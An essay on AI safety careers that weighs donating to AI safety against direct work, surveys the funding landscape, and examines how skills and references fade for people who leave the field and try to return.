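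A large fall in AI shares would hit several funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One contributor quoted an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true chance was higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, have much of their wealth tied to AI. The Next Web makes a similar point about company and employee donations, which all come from the same few businesses.

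A donor whose salary doesn't depend on AI would be especially useful after an AI crash, though perhaps less than it seems. Chen's contributors also suggested that an AI slump could bring down the wider economy, in which case many engineers and traders would lose their jobs too. If AI progress slowed at the same time, safety work might become less urgent.

Good projects can go unfunded even when funders have big budgets. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had limited its technical safety funding. But its staff had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with $200,000 to more than $200 million available for each. It would have less reason to look for founders if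 it already had plenty of good proposals.

This suggests that another $200,000 given to a large, general fund will often buy less than a researcher-year, so the $2 million column may be more accurate for such gifts. A small donor who wants to do better has to find something to fund that large funders miss or refuse.

### What small donors can fund that large ones do not

Coefficient Giving itself says that such projects exist. Its largest backer, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, turns down some projects that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* claims that Coefficient can typically offer outside donors grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. That claim is part of an appeal for donors. Coefficient wants people who can give more than $250,000 a year, which rules out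 the engineer and, narrowly, the trader.

Other routes also have minimums. Longview Philanthropy's private funds take donors who give over $100,000, and it is closing a more accessible fund. Lightcone Commons, where donors pay evaluators to recommend grants, asks donors to consider seriously whether they might give at least $50,000 in the coming round. Of the trader and the engineer, only the trader could use these routes.

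The obvious place for small donors to give used to be the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants of about $10,000 to $150,000, many of them to individuals. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it and is raising money beyond its seed grant of about $1 million. By November it had not published any grants, but it had promised a report by the end of the year. On Manifund, donors can choose projects themselves or give to someone who chooses for them.

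The best evidence of unfunded small projects comes from grantmaking.ai, a programme run under Manifund. It gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each, although reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects and the other 58 needed similar amounts, funding those 58 would have taken another $1.8 million, about what 66 engineers or seven traders would donate in a year. Some of the 58 may have found money since, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and expected to give out about $45 million in its first round.

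Very small grants are easier to get than they were. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000, and it took an average of five days to decide on them. A donor who buys a student a few months of computing time may well be paying for something BlueDot would have funded the same week.

A donor can also end up paying for something that richer people would have funded. In Lightcone Commons, for example, donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If a donor with $50,000 and one with $10 million supported the same project, the smaller donor would pay about 0.5% of the cost. That would save the larger donor a little money, but the project would get the same amount as it would have without the smaller donor.

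Former trainees have one advantage as donors because they know people in the field. Someone who spent three months in a fellowship may know which member of the cohort does careful work but writes bad applications, and a large funder can't easily learn that. Lightcone Commons notes that many of the most effective grants are small and that many projects need specialist knowledge to assess. Judging friends' projects is risky, though, so a donor should at least ask someone less involved for their opinion.

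Donations from a software engineer at a hospital also give a group more independence than donations from one at an AI company. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. If much of the field's new money comes from Anthropic shares, groups that want to criticise Anthropic or lobby for rules it opposes will need money from elsewhere.

Institutions also avoid some projects to protect their reputations or because their procedures get in the way. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said it closed partly because of friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mainly with Tallinn's money, some applications that evaluators recommended in 2026 did not go forward after a confused process. An individual donor can ignore such constraints, but institutions sometimes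 reject a project because it is bad or harmful.

### Give now or invest first?

The Sailor proposed to invest most of the money first. If AI removes white-collar jobs and concentrates wealth, people who bought shares early could do an unusual amount of good later, when few other wealthy people care about helping. The Sailor would still give at least 10% in the meantime, and saw the fortune mainly as a way to protect people from destitution rather than to fund alignment research.

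Abramovitch replied that if AI is about to change everything, the next 5 to 10 years are the time to spend money on making it safe, and people who try to get rich first would miss them. He also thought people should be suspicious of the plan to get rich first because it looks so much like ordinary self-interest.

Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, estimated that The Sailor would have about £635,000 by the end of 2030. Häberli assumed £50,000 in initial savings, a further £110,000 saved each year for four years from a £300,000 salary, and a 10% annual return. That would put The Sailor at around the 92nd percentile of wealth in the UK, which is comfortable but far from enough to shape events. Häberli guessed that more than 500 people in effective altruism would be richer. The Sailor accepted much of this but still thought the money could change some people's lives.

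For AI safety, whether to give now or later depends on when money will be scarcer. At a 10% return, $1 becomes $1.46 after four years, so waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar given then does at least 68% as much good as a dollar given today. The main funders' giving has roughly tripled in a year, and many Anthropic employees can start selling most of their shares in spring 2027. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to total funding, another tripling by then would cut that value to a third, and the donor would do better to give now.

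Coefficient Giving reasons similarly about global health. It is speeding up its giving partly because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, and it also wants to build up projects that later donors can expand (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

There is a serious counterargument. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If a dollar bought far more research then than it does now, saving some money for that period would make sense. But large foundations could do the saving, and they would still have far more money than any engineer.

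The choice of investments matters for people who do wait to donate. AI shares would rise most when AI companies' employees are richest and fall most when funders are short of money, so a donor who held mostly AI shares would have the most to give when donations matter least. Some donors accept this because the same shares would pay off if AI advanced dangerously fast. A small donor who wants to replace lost funding after a crash would need other investments.

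### What donors say, and whether they give

Jeff Kaufman is the best-documented case. He was a software engineer at Google in Boston, and he and his wife, Julia Wise, publicly pledged 30% of their income and usually aimed to give about half. In December 2022 he said they had given about $2 million over 13 years, about half of it on GiveWell's recommendations. 80,000 Hours quotes him as feeling "very proud". Straight out of college, he was earning more than his parents, and giving half seemed to him "the least I could be doing".

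Several things helped Kaufman earn to give. He enjoyed his job, his wife, Julia Wise, had introduced him to the idea, and the couple published their income and donations every year. They also have three children, so earning to give is possible with a family, at least on a Google salary. But in 2022 he left Google to work on detecting pandemics early, and he and Wise now expect to do more good through their work than through their donations, which are much smaller than before.

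His experience may not be typical. 80,000 Hours chose him as an example, and most people who give up after a year never write about it. He also gave mainly to established charities, whereas someone who funds AI safety may spend evenings reading proposals from strangers. The trader in the worked case would have to live on £45,000 among colleagues who spend several times as much. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues strongly influence what seems normal, and recommends making a public pledge, having friends who also give and finding a workplace where donating doesn't seem strange.

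Nobody seems to have counted how many people who plan to earn to give for AI safety go on to do it. 80,000 Hours was very worried at first that people wouldn't follow through, but says that over ten years it has seen many keep to their plans by taking such precautions. Abramovitch commented on The Sailor's post that he had seen "a shocking amount" of people who earn to give but don't seem to give much, particularly to AI safety. Both accounts are impressions, and 80,000 Hours is more likely to hear from people who kept giving, while Abramovitch may not see donations made privately or to other causes.

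Anyone using the comparison should therefore multiply *D* by an honest guess at the chance of following through. If the engineer has only a 50% chance of giving the planned $26,600 each year, *D* falls to $13,300. With a 10% chance of a safety job, another year of looking is then worthwhile if Δ exceeds only $133,000. A monthly transfer on payday would probably raise the chance of following through more than a firm intention to give at the end of the year.

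## Do skills stay current enough for a return?

An engineer who plans to donate for 18 months and then look at safety vacancies again risks finding that safety employers no longer want them. The danger is skill depreciation, in which skills lose value through disuse or because the field has moved on. General programming skills last through years of ordinary software work and usually improve. Knowledge of current safety methods can go out of date within months, but a good programmer can probably relearn the basics in weeks. Research judgement and references from people in the field are much harder to recover, and employers care about them most.

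Nobody has tested former trainees before and after a few years in another career, so the table is a judgement based on what employers say they want and on studies of other technical workers.

| What a technical safety job requires | How fast it ages | In an ordinary software job | In a machine-learning job outside safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | Over many years | Improves | Improves |
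| Machine-learning engineering | Over a year or two | Lapses unless the job involves models | Improves |
| Knowledge of current safety methods | Within months | Lapses | Mostly lapses |
| Research judgement | Slowly, but it needs practice to grow | Mostly stops growing | Grows if the job includes experiments |
| Contacts and references | Over a few years | Lapse | Lapse unless colleagues work on safety |

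A trading job resembles the software column, except that traders who do research also get regular practice at testing ideas on noisy data.

### Programming skills last longer than particular tools

The best measurements of how technical skills age come from *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020), which compared the skills listed in 22.7 million American online job ads from 2007 and 2019. A skill counted as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either had not existed in 2007 or had become 20 times as common. It counted as obsolete if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had since disappeared or become at most a fifth as common.

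In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% across all occupations. But only about 16% of the 2007 advertisements in this field listed a skill that was obsolete 12 years later. The average advertisement in the data listed nine skills, so most of the skills employers wanted in 2007 were still in use in 2019. A programmer who returned after 12 years would more often have lacked a new skill, such as Python, than have found their old ones obsolete.

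Employers in computing and engineering asked for new skills about as often when hiring experienced workers as when hiring beginners. About 41% of advertisements listed a new skill, both for beginners and for people with at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for jobs that required four years or more.

This constant relearning affects pay. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. Deming and Noray argue that the gap narrows because experience adds less to a person's value when the tasks keep changing. They also found that graduates in fast-changing fields tend to move to slower-changing occupations as they age, so some movement out of technical work is normal.

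These results apply only partly to AI safety. Deming and Noray compared only two years, so they can't tell whether employers stopped asking for a skill in 2009 or 2018, and their data end before AI could write much useful code. Job advertisements are also more likely to list tools than to describe ability. The pay figures cover graduates at different ages, most of whom had never left their field and come back.

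*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) studies how programmers in an online labour market adapted after Steve Jobs announced in 2010 that Apple would not support Adobe Flash, then a popular set of tools for building interactive websites. An earlier version of the paper reports that hours worked on Flash fell a lot while wages hardly changed, because Flash developers quickly moved to other kinds of work. Younger developers who already had another skill to use moved fastest.

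This is encouraging for a former trainee who needs to learn a new library, but less encouraging about getting hired. Flash developers were moving into the large market for ordinary programming, while a returner is trying to enter a small field with few junior posts. Stable wages for the remaining Flash work also don't show that everyone who switched did well.

### Machine-learning engineering and large systems

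ARENA's January 2026 course gives some idea of what programmers from outside the field lack. On average, participants rated their ability with PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, at 4.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.4 after it. They guessed that the introductory week, which covers PyTorch and the basics of neural networks, would have taken them 1.6 weeks on their own. Someone who has used PyTorch before and let it lapse would presumably need less time.

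These are self-ratings, and ARENA had doubts about them too. At the end, it asked participants how accurate their initial ratings of their knowledge had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right.

An ordinary software career helps most by giving people experience of large systems, which a short course cannot supply. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 people about hiring, from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. For technical roles, they complained that candidates could not find their way around a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly or coordinate with other teams. They also wanted people who knew when code needed to last and when a quick script would do. A software engineer at a bank or an online shop practises all of this every week, whereas a fellow on a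 three-month research project may write every line of code themselves.

The interviewees valued senior software experience most for putting safety research into practice at frontier labs. For example, a technique that makes a model refuse dangerous requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. They thought this work required years in industry and that nobody could study it properly outside a lab. But the labs fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. An ordinary engineering job at a frontier lab might therefore be a quicker way back to safety work than a better-paid job at a trading firm, although the engineer would be helping to build more powerful AI in the meantime. The labs do consider outsiders for safety research, particularly those with specific expertise such as testing language models.

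MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. It also runs a fellowship, so it has some interest in finding that employers value what fellowships provide.

### How quickly safety methods change

ARENA warns in its report on the January course that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. It had just finished its largest expansion of teaching material so far and planned to add more before its next course in May.

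| Part of the course | Taught in January 2026 | Added or planned for the next course |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Transformers, circuits, linear probes, sparse autoencoders | More on linear probes, plus activation oracles and attribution graphs |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Standard methods and training on human feedback | Training on tasks whose answers a computer can check |
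| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | Designing tests and running AI agents | AI control and case studies |
| Alignment science | No separate chapter | Five sets of exercises, including why models misbehave and how to use AI agents to investigate them |

The table suggests that methods accumulate as well as go out of date. ARENA lists no removed topics, and the new material builds on the old. Someone who learned in January how a transformer works would still need that knowledge to understand an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model combine to produce an answer. Linear probes, which look for a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity, appear in both columns, so some of the additions cover established methods in more depth. Since this was ARENA's largest expansion, someone returning after a typical gap between courses would probably have less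 to learn.

ARENA's participants also guessed how long they would have needed to learn each part of the course alone.

| Part of the course | Time with ARENA | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 1 week | 1.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 week | 3.2 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 week | 3.0 weeks |
| Evaluations | 1 week | 1.6 weeks |
| **Total** | **4 weeks** | **9.4 weeks** |

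The 9.4 weeks is a rough guide to how long it takes to learn the methods. Nobody studied the material alone for comparison, and people who have just enjoyed a course may overestimate how much it helped. The figure is probably too high for most returners, who would already know some of the material. It could be too low for someone who has to study after work, or who gets stuck without a teacher to ask.

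The new alignment science chapter is a better guide to what a returner would have to catch up on. ARENA designed each of its five sets of exercises to take one or two days, or 5 to 10 days in total. Participants thought that working alone would take 9.4 weeks instead of the taught course's 4, or about 2.35 times as long. At that rate, a returner would need about 12 to 24 working days for the chapter, or two and a half to five weeks. An engineer who studied for five hours a week after work would need 19 to 38 weeks, which is longer than the gap of less than four months between the end of ARENA's January course and the start of its next one.

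It may be more sensible to ignore most new methods while away and then study full-time before applying, because some of the methods that come out in the first year will be useless by the second. Luu makes the same argument about AI tools in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Someone who starts using them a year later ends up less than a year behind, because much of what the early users learned is already obsolete. But a person who stops reading about AI safety altogether may lose interest in returning.

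None of these estimates include judgement or contacts. The 9.4-week estimate covers the four taught weeks of ARENA but not the final week, when participants do their own project. A person can complete every exercise and still not know which experiment is worth running next, because someone else chose the problems in the exercises and knows they have answers.

### Falling behind colleagues and newcomers

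Deming and Noray's model of careers helps to separate two ways of being out of date. In the model, a worker's pay in year *t* is:

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

Here *w* is the general level of pay in the career, *H* is what the worker learned in training, *a* is how much they learn on the job each year, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. Learning raises pay, while new tasks reduce the value of everything the worker already knows.

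In this example, which uses invented numbers, two people finish the same fellowship with 10 units of knowledge about current methods. One stays in AI safety and learns 1 unit a year, while the other leaves and learns nothing relevant. Setting pay aside, the table compares their useful knowledge two years later (*t* = 3) under the model with that of someone who has just finished an updated fellowship.

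| | 5% of tasks are new each year | 20% of tasks are new each year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in AI safety | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| Left for two years | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Has just finished training | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In both columns, the person who left has 83% as much useful knowledge as the person who stayed, because fast change makes both people's old knowledge obsolete. But the person who left falls much further behind the newcomer when methods change quickly. So on methods, a returner has more reason to worry about the latest class of fellows, who are applying for the same junior posts, than about former colleagues. A few weeks of study could close most of that gap.

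The model is too simple to predict anyone's chances. It assumes that people learn the same amount every year, but researchers in a fast-moving field probably learn more when they have to. It also assumes that all knowledge goes out of date at the same rate, so it fits knowledge of methods much better than judgement or management skills.

AI may be making research methods go out of date faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and measured improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If safety methods were also changing 1.9 times as fast, 18 months away would leave someone as far behind as 34 months used to. Nobody has shown that they are changing that fast,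 and benchmark scores are a poor measure of how quickly a research method goes out of use. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Judgement and references are harder to replace

The people MATS interviewed described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. They used the term to mean the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance.

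An outside job develops some of this ability. An experienced software engineer has learned to estimate how long work will take and to abandon a bad design, and a trader who does research has seen plenty of exciting patterns turn out to be noise. A doctoral student in a neighbouring field probably gets the closest practice, since they choose questions and defend their results to critics. But none of them learns which results would matter for AI safety. MATS similarly gives research experience from distant fields a lower score.

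References are the biggest problem for someone who has been away. Interviewees trusted the word of someone who had worked directly with a candidate more than they trusted credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave particular weight to referees whose standards they knew. They dismissed ordinary academic references partly because every professor calls their students brilliant.

Time away weakens a reference even if the mentor still likes the person. After two years, a mentor will remember fewer details and can't comment on anything the person has done since. A manager at a software company can describe recent work in detail, but a safety employer can't tell how high that manager's standards are. The mentor's reference may not have been very informative even when it was recent, since interviewees said that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish an independent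 researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

Interviewees wanted mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Fellows who expect to leave could ask for one while the mentor still remembers the project. The evaluation would become dated, but it would be far more useful than emailing the same mentor three years later. Some interviewees also suggested four-week work trials designed only to assess candidates. These would suit returners particularly well because employers could see their current skills, though anyone with a job would have to take a month off.

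Contacts are also a large part of what training provides. When ARENA asked its 29 participants what was the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 mentioned personal connections and 14 mentioned machine-learning skills. A returner who studies the same material at home, as alfredclwong did after leaving Optiver, gains the skills without the connections.

In governance, the interviewees most wanted people who understood policy and had worked in government. They thought many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how a policy gets made, and couldn't learn this from reading alone. They also wanted people who could explain technical issues to non-experts, work with opponents and accept a partial win. A trainee who leaves AI safety to spend two years on transport policy may come back better qualified for AI policy than when they left, while two years of writing trading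 software would add much less.

### Does time away count against an applicant?

Labour economists often study career gaps by sending employers invented CVs that are identical except for a period without work. Nobody seems to have done this with AI safety employers, and it would be difficult in a small field where employers rely on people they know.

Most returners also have no gap in employment. If someone left a fellowship for a software company, their CV lacks recent safety work but shows that another employer wanted them. Someone who spent two years applying for safety jobs instead may have kept up with the methods, but will find that time harder to explain. Employers who worry about a long period without work may be wondering why nobody hired the applicant. With a returner, they are more likely to wonder whether the person still cares about AI safety and whether they will leave again.

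A recent project shows that someone returning to AI safety can use current methods, gives them a reason to talk to researchers, and gives a potential referee something to assess. Even a small project is probably better evidence of commitment than a cover letter, though an applicant who has been working 60 hours a week on a trading desk may not have had time for one.

### What AI agents do to the value of coding

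AI agents are now taking over much of the junior work that returners might once have done. On 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published reports on how its researchers use these agents. The later report, *Research acceleration*, measures how coding agents speed up AI research and where they still perform unevenly.

The Rundown AI reports that the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks changed over that period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

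EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives coding agents success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The second task is close to the production engineering that MATS's interviewees said took years in industry to learn. For now, this suggests that experience with large systems is remaining more useful than the ability to write a short script or watch an experiment for errors.

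Agents are also replacing some help that researchers used to get from each other. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A returner who has forgotten how to configure a training run can now get much of that help from an agent, which makes having been away less of a disadvantage, although every other applicant can get the same help.

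People still do most of the planning. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced up to August, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed human intervention at least once. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

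So judgement is worth more than coding today, but a trainee planning to return in three years can't assume it still will be. In the same report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical and asked at a company that sells such agents, but the answer is a bad sign for anyone hoping to return as an extra pair of hands.

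MATS heard similar views from employers a year earlier. Some teams at frontier labs said the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and were starting to let agents build whole features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted the agents' code, which someone then had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and thought AI was raising the standard for new hires.

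Employers in late 2025 still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, though they expected AI to take over much of that work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These forecasts may be wrong. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring had held up, its author replied that nobody had formally checked.

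The choice of outside job therefore matters more than it used to. An engineer who spends two years reviewing other people's code and supervising agents on a large system practises skills that safety employers expect to need, while one who spends that time on small, well-specified tasks practises what agents already do fairly well. A high salary doesn't show which kind of work a job involves, so someone who is earning to give and hopes to return should ask what they would be responsible for before accepting an offer.

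Some people may come back more easily in a different role. Employers told MATS that they increasingly needed people to run projects across several organisations and turn technical work into action, which fits the shortage of research managers that Żurek found. Management skills change more slowly than interpretability methods. An outside employer will also often let a 28-year-old lead a team sooner than a small research group with one senior scientist can. A former fellow who has managed eight engineers could be a stronger candidate for one of these posts than they were for a junior research job, provided they still know enough about AI safety to understand the researchers' work.

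## Who has come back, and what made it possible?

Nobody seems to have published a full account of training in AI safety, leaving for unrelated work and later returning to a paid safety job. The closest cases are one unpaid return to research and one possible return to operations. Many more accounts come from people who first entered AI safety after years in another career. These accounts show that outside experience and a late start don't rule people out, but their writers never had to explain to a safety employer why they had left the field.

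### How safety hiring grew and shrank

Returning to AI safety depends on job openings. There is no continuous record of AI safety hiring, only estimates of spending, staff numbers and job advertisements that cover different years.

The field grew slowly from 2010 to about 2020 and much faster after that. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, donors in effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Its estimates for the four main funds add up to about $117 million in 2022. About $32 million of that came from the FTX Future Fund. Bankman-Fried's companies financed the fund, which made these grants between February and August.

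FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team resigned the same day. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some researchers at top universities never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety about $13 million in its first round of 2023, up from $7 million in all of 2022, but that replaced only a small part of the loss.

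The loss probably hurt people living on grants most. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes quitting a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 to study for a year on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. FTX collapsed within weeks, and then ChatGPT made AI famous. Safety organisations that turned Prometheus down usually said they had received 400 to 700 applications for the post. Prometheus did some temporary work for an underfunded organisation and reached final interviews at large labs, but had no lasting job at the time of writing. One commenter thought, without being sure, that most people who wanted funding for alignment work could not get it.

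Employers as a whole kept hiring after FTX collapsed in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) counts the AI jobs on its job board, which lists only work that might help reduce the largest risks. The number of postings rose throughout 2023, averaging 63 a month, then levelled off at an average of 105 a month in 2024 and reached a new record in January 2025. 80,000 Hours also got better at finding jobs over this period, which may explain some of the increase.

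Job postings seem to have grown more slowly after 2024. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers the same board from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. The earlier averages imply roughly 1,900 jobs for 2023 and 2024, which leaves about 1,750 for the next 14 months, or around 120 a month. If the two counts define AI jobs in the same way, monthly postings grew by two-thirds between 2023 and 2024 but only by about 15% after that.

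Some teams have grown much faster than this. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while the non-profit FAR.AI and MATS itself were doubling. But a team of 20 that triples in size adds only 40 jobs.

Estimates of the number of people working at AI safety organisations also rose, from about 400 for 2022 to about 1,100 in the 2025 estimate. Some of that increase may come from better counting. Almost 300 of the roughly 490 non-technical staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations that had existed by 2022, but the earlier estimate found only about 100 non-technical staff in total. Those organisations have probably grown, but the first count may also have missed some organisations.

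People who left before 2023 would find many unfamiliar employers if they came back. About two-fifths of the technical staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the testing group Apollo Research. Some could not return to their old jobs because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest research groups, stopped its technical research the same year.

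Growth in government has been uneven. The UK institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector job ads in Żurek's data. In the United States, 80,000 Hours noticed more people searching for jobs in Washington in February 2025, when the Trump administration was looking for federal jobs to cut.

### Which kinds of post grew

Most of the growth on the 80,000 Hours job board was in posts asking for one to four or five to nine years of experience, which were also the most common. There were far fewer posts for complete beginners. Senior posts were also less common, but 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want very experienced people and may not advertise for them.

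This could help some people who leave. For example, a fellow who can't find an entry-level job at 22 and works as a software engineer for two years would then qualify for one of the groups that grew most, if safety employers count that experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot found that only 11 of its 69 vacancies gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum among those was four.

Employers don't always value experience from elsewhere. A commenter under *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government. Several people told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. The commenter thought this was wrong about public health, where staff often have to handle new problems with little information. Governance employers, however, told MATS that they wanted people who had worked in government.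 Employers may therefore react very differently to the same returner's CV.

Żurek's data show which skills different employers advertised for. The percentages overlap because many advertisements listed more than one skill.

| Type of post | Advertisements | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
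| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Leadership, all employers | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

These are totals for three years, so they show the mix of jobs but not which kinds grew fastest. They also miss jobs that employers fill privately.

More hiring does not help everyone equally. Only 8.6% of the leadership posts listed research as a main skill, so more of them would do little for a junior researcher. A software engineer who wants to work in government depends heavily on one employer, the UK institute. A third of its advertisements asked for software engineering, compared with about 12% of those from other public institutions.

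Information security is the clearest opening for people with outside experience. Prometheus left cybersecurity to study alignment research, but AI companies asked for security skills in almost half of the job advertisements. Commenters on the post suggested working on security for AI, for example to stop thieves from copying a company's models. Someone who leaves a fellowship for a security job may be gaining experience that AI companies want more often than research experience.

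Research jobs can be hard to get even in a team that is expanding. Kidd said managers at OpenAI were supervising 10 to 20 people each, and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team was supervising 18. A manager with 18 staff has little time to train another, so growing teams look for people who can soon lead research themselves. Kidd said hiring managers told him they had the money and needed to hire, but applicants were not good enough. He also said organisations with 10 to 30 staff had the most trouble finding people to manage researchers, and he expected such managers to become the most sought-after group overall within a year or two.

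### Two possible returns

The better-documented case is the commenter on Möhn's post who resumed alignment research in 2017, about 12 years after giving it up. They credited a software engineering job with giving them the confidence, and no mentor, fellowship or vacancy seems to have helped. But the research was an unpaid hobby, so it doesn't count as a return to AI safety under the main-work rule.

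The other possible case is Möhn, who may now work in operations at Ashgro. Möhn has not confirmed this or published an explanation of how it came about. Helping AI Safety Camp after leaving may have made the job easier to get.

Neither case shows that an old mentor, a second fellowship or an open application can bring someone back into paid safety research. The best available evidence on these routes comes from people entering the field for the first time.

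### First entries from other careers

Alex Irpan moved to AI safety without changing employer, joining Google DeepMind's safety team in July 2024 after eight years in robotics (*Switching to AI safety*, Irpan 2024). Irpan had first considered such a move three years earlier. By 2024 Irpan was one of the robotics team's most senior members, had outlasted three managers, and felt a need for change. This fits reports to MATS that large labs fill many applied safety posts with engineers they already employ. This route is open only to former fellows who already work at an AI company, so it wouldn't help someone at a bank.

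People can still try to enter AI safety after a long delay. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is by a software developer who became interested in the field in 2018 but doubted that the work would suit them. In 2022, feeling more certain, they left software development to try to become a safety research engineer.

Older workers have moved too. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes a late-career change that began with conversations between the author and their son in 2022. The author was still looking for a way into the field in March 2025, but an update reports that they succeeded on 3 June 2025. The move took about three years from the first conversations, longer than many people could go without other work.

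Another newcomer spent 18 months changing careers and applied for ten positions without getting an interview. They took BlueDot Impact's alignment course, got career advice from 80,000 Hours and met people at conferences in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They eventually became a research manager at MATS, one of the hardest roles to fill in the field. They described the job as partly project management and partly coaching, so a good record in either would help an applicant more than it would for a junior research post.

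ARENA's January 2026 course is the best evidence that such people are not unusual. Seven of its 29 participants had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and ARENA says a large proportion were mid-career engineers hoping to move into AI safety. Most participants were between their mid-twenties and early thirties, so "mid-career" here means younger than in most professions.

The same course admitted four people who had impressed ARENA in earlier application rounds but had been unable to attend. ARENA chose another 34 people from about 370 new applications, but nine of those 34 could not come, so 29 people attended in total. The four admissions show that a strong application can still count in a later round, but they don't show whether ARENA reconsiders people it has turned down, because it had not rejected any of the four before.

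A place on a course is also much less than a job. ARENA looks for people who can already program and know something about AI safety, then teaches them for five weeks, whereas an employer wants someone who can start work.

### Moving from donations to direct work

People who are earning to give sometimes leave to do direct work, and one of them, Nate Soares, went on to run MIRI. He was a software engineer at Google who had spent years on ideas for better systems of government. In *On saving the world*, Soares describes coming across the case for AI risk on LessWrong and agreeing with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013. He was afraid he had started too late to do more than give money. He was willing to do that, but the fear pushed him to study mathematics and logic as fast as he could.

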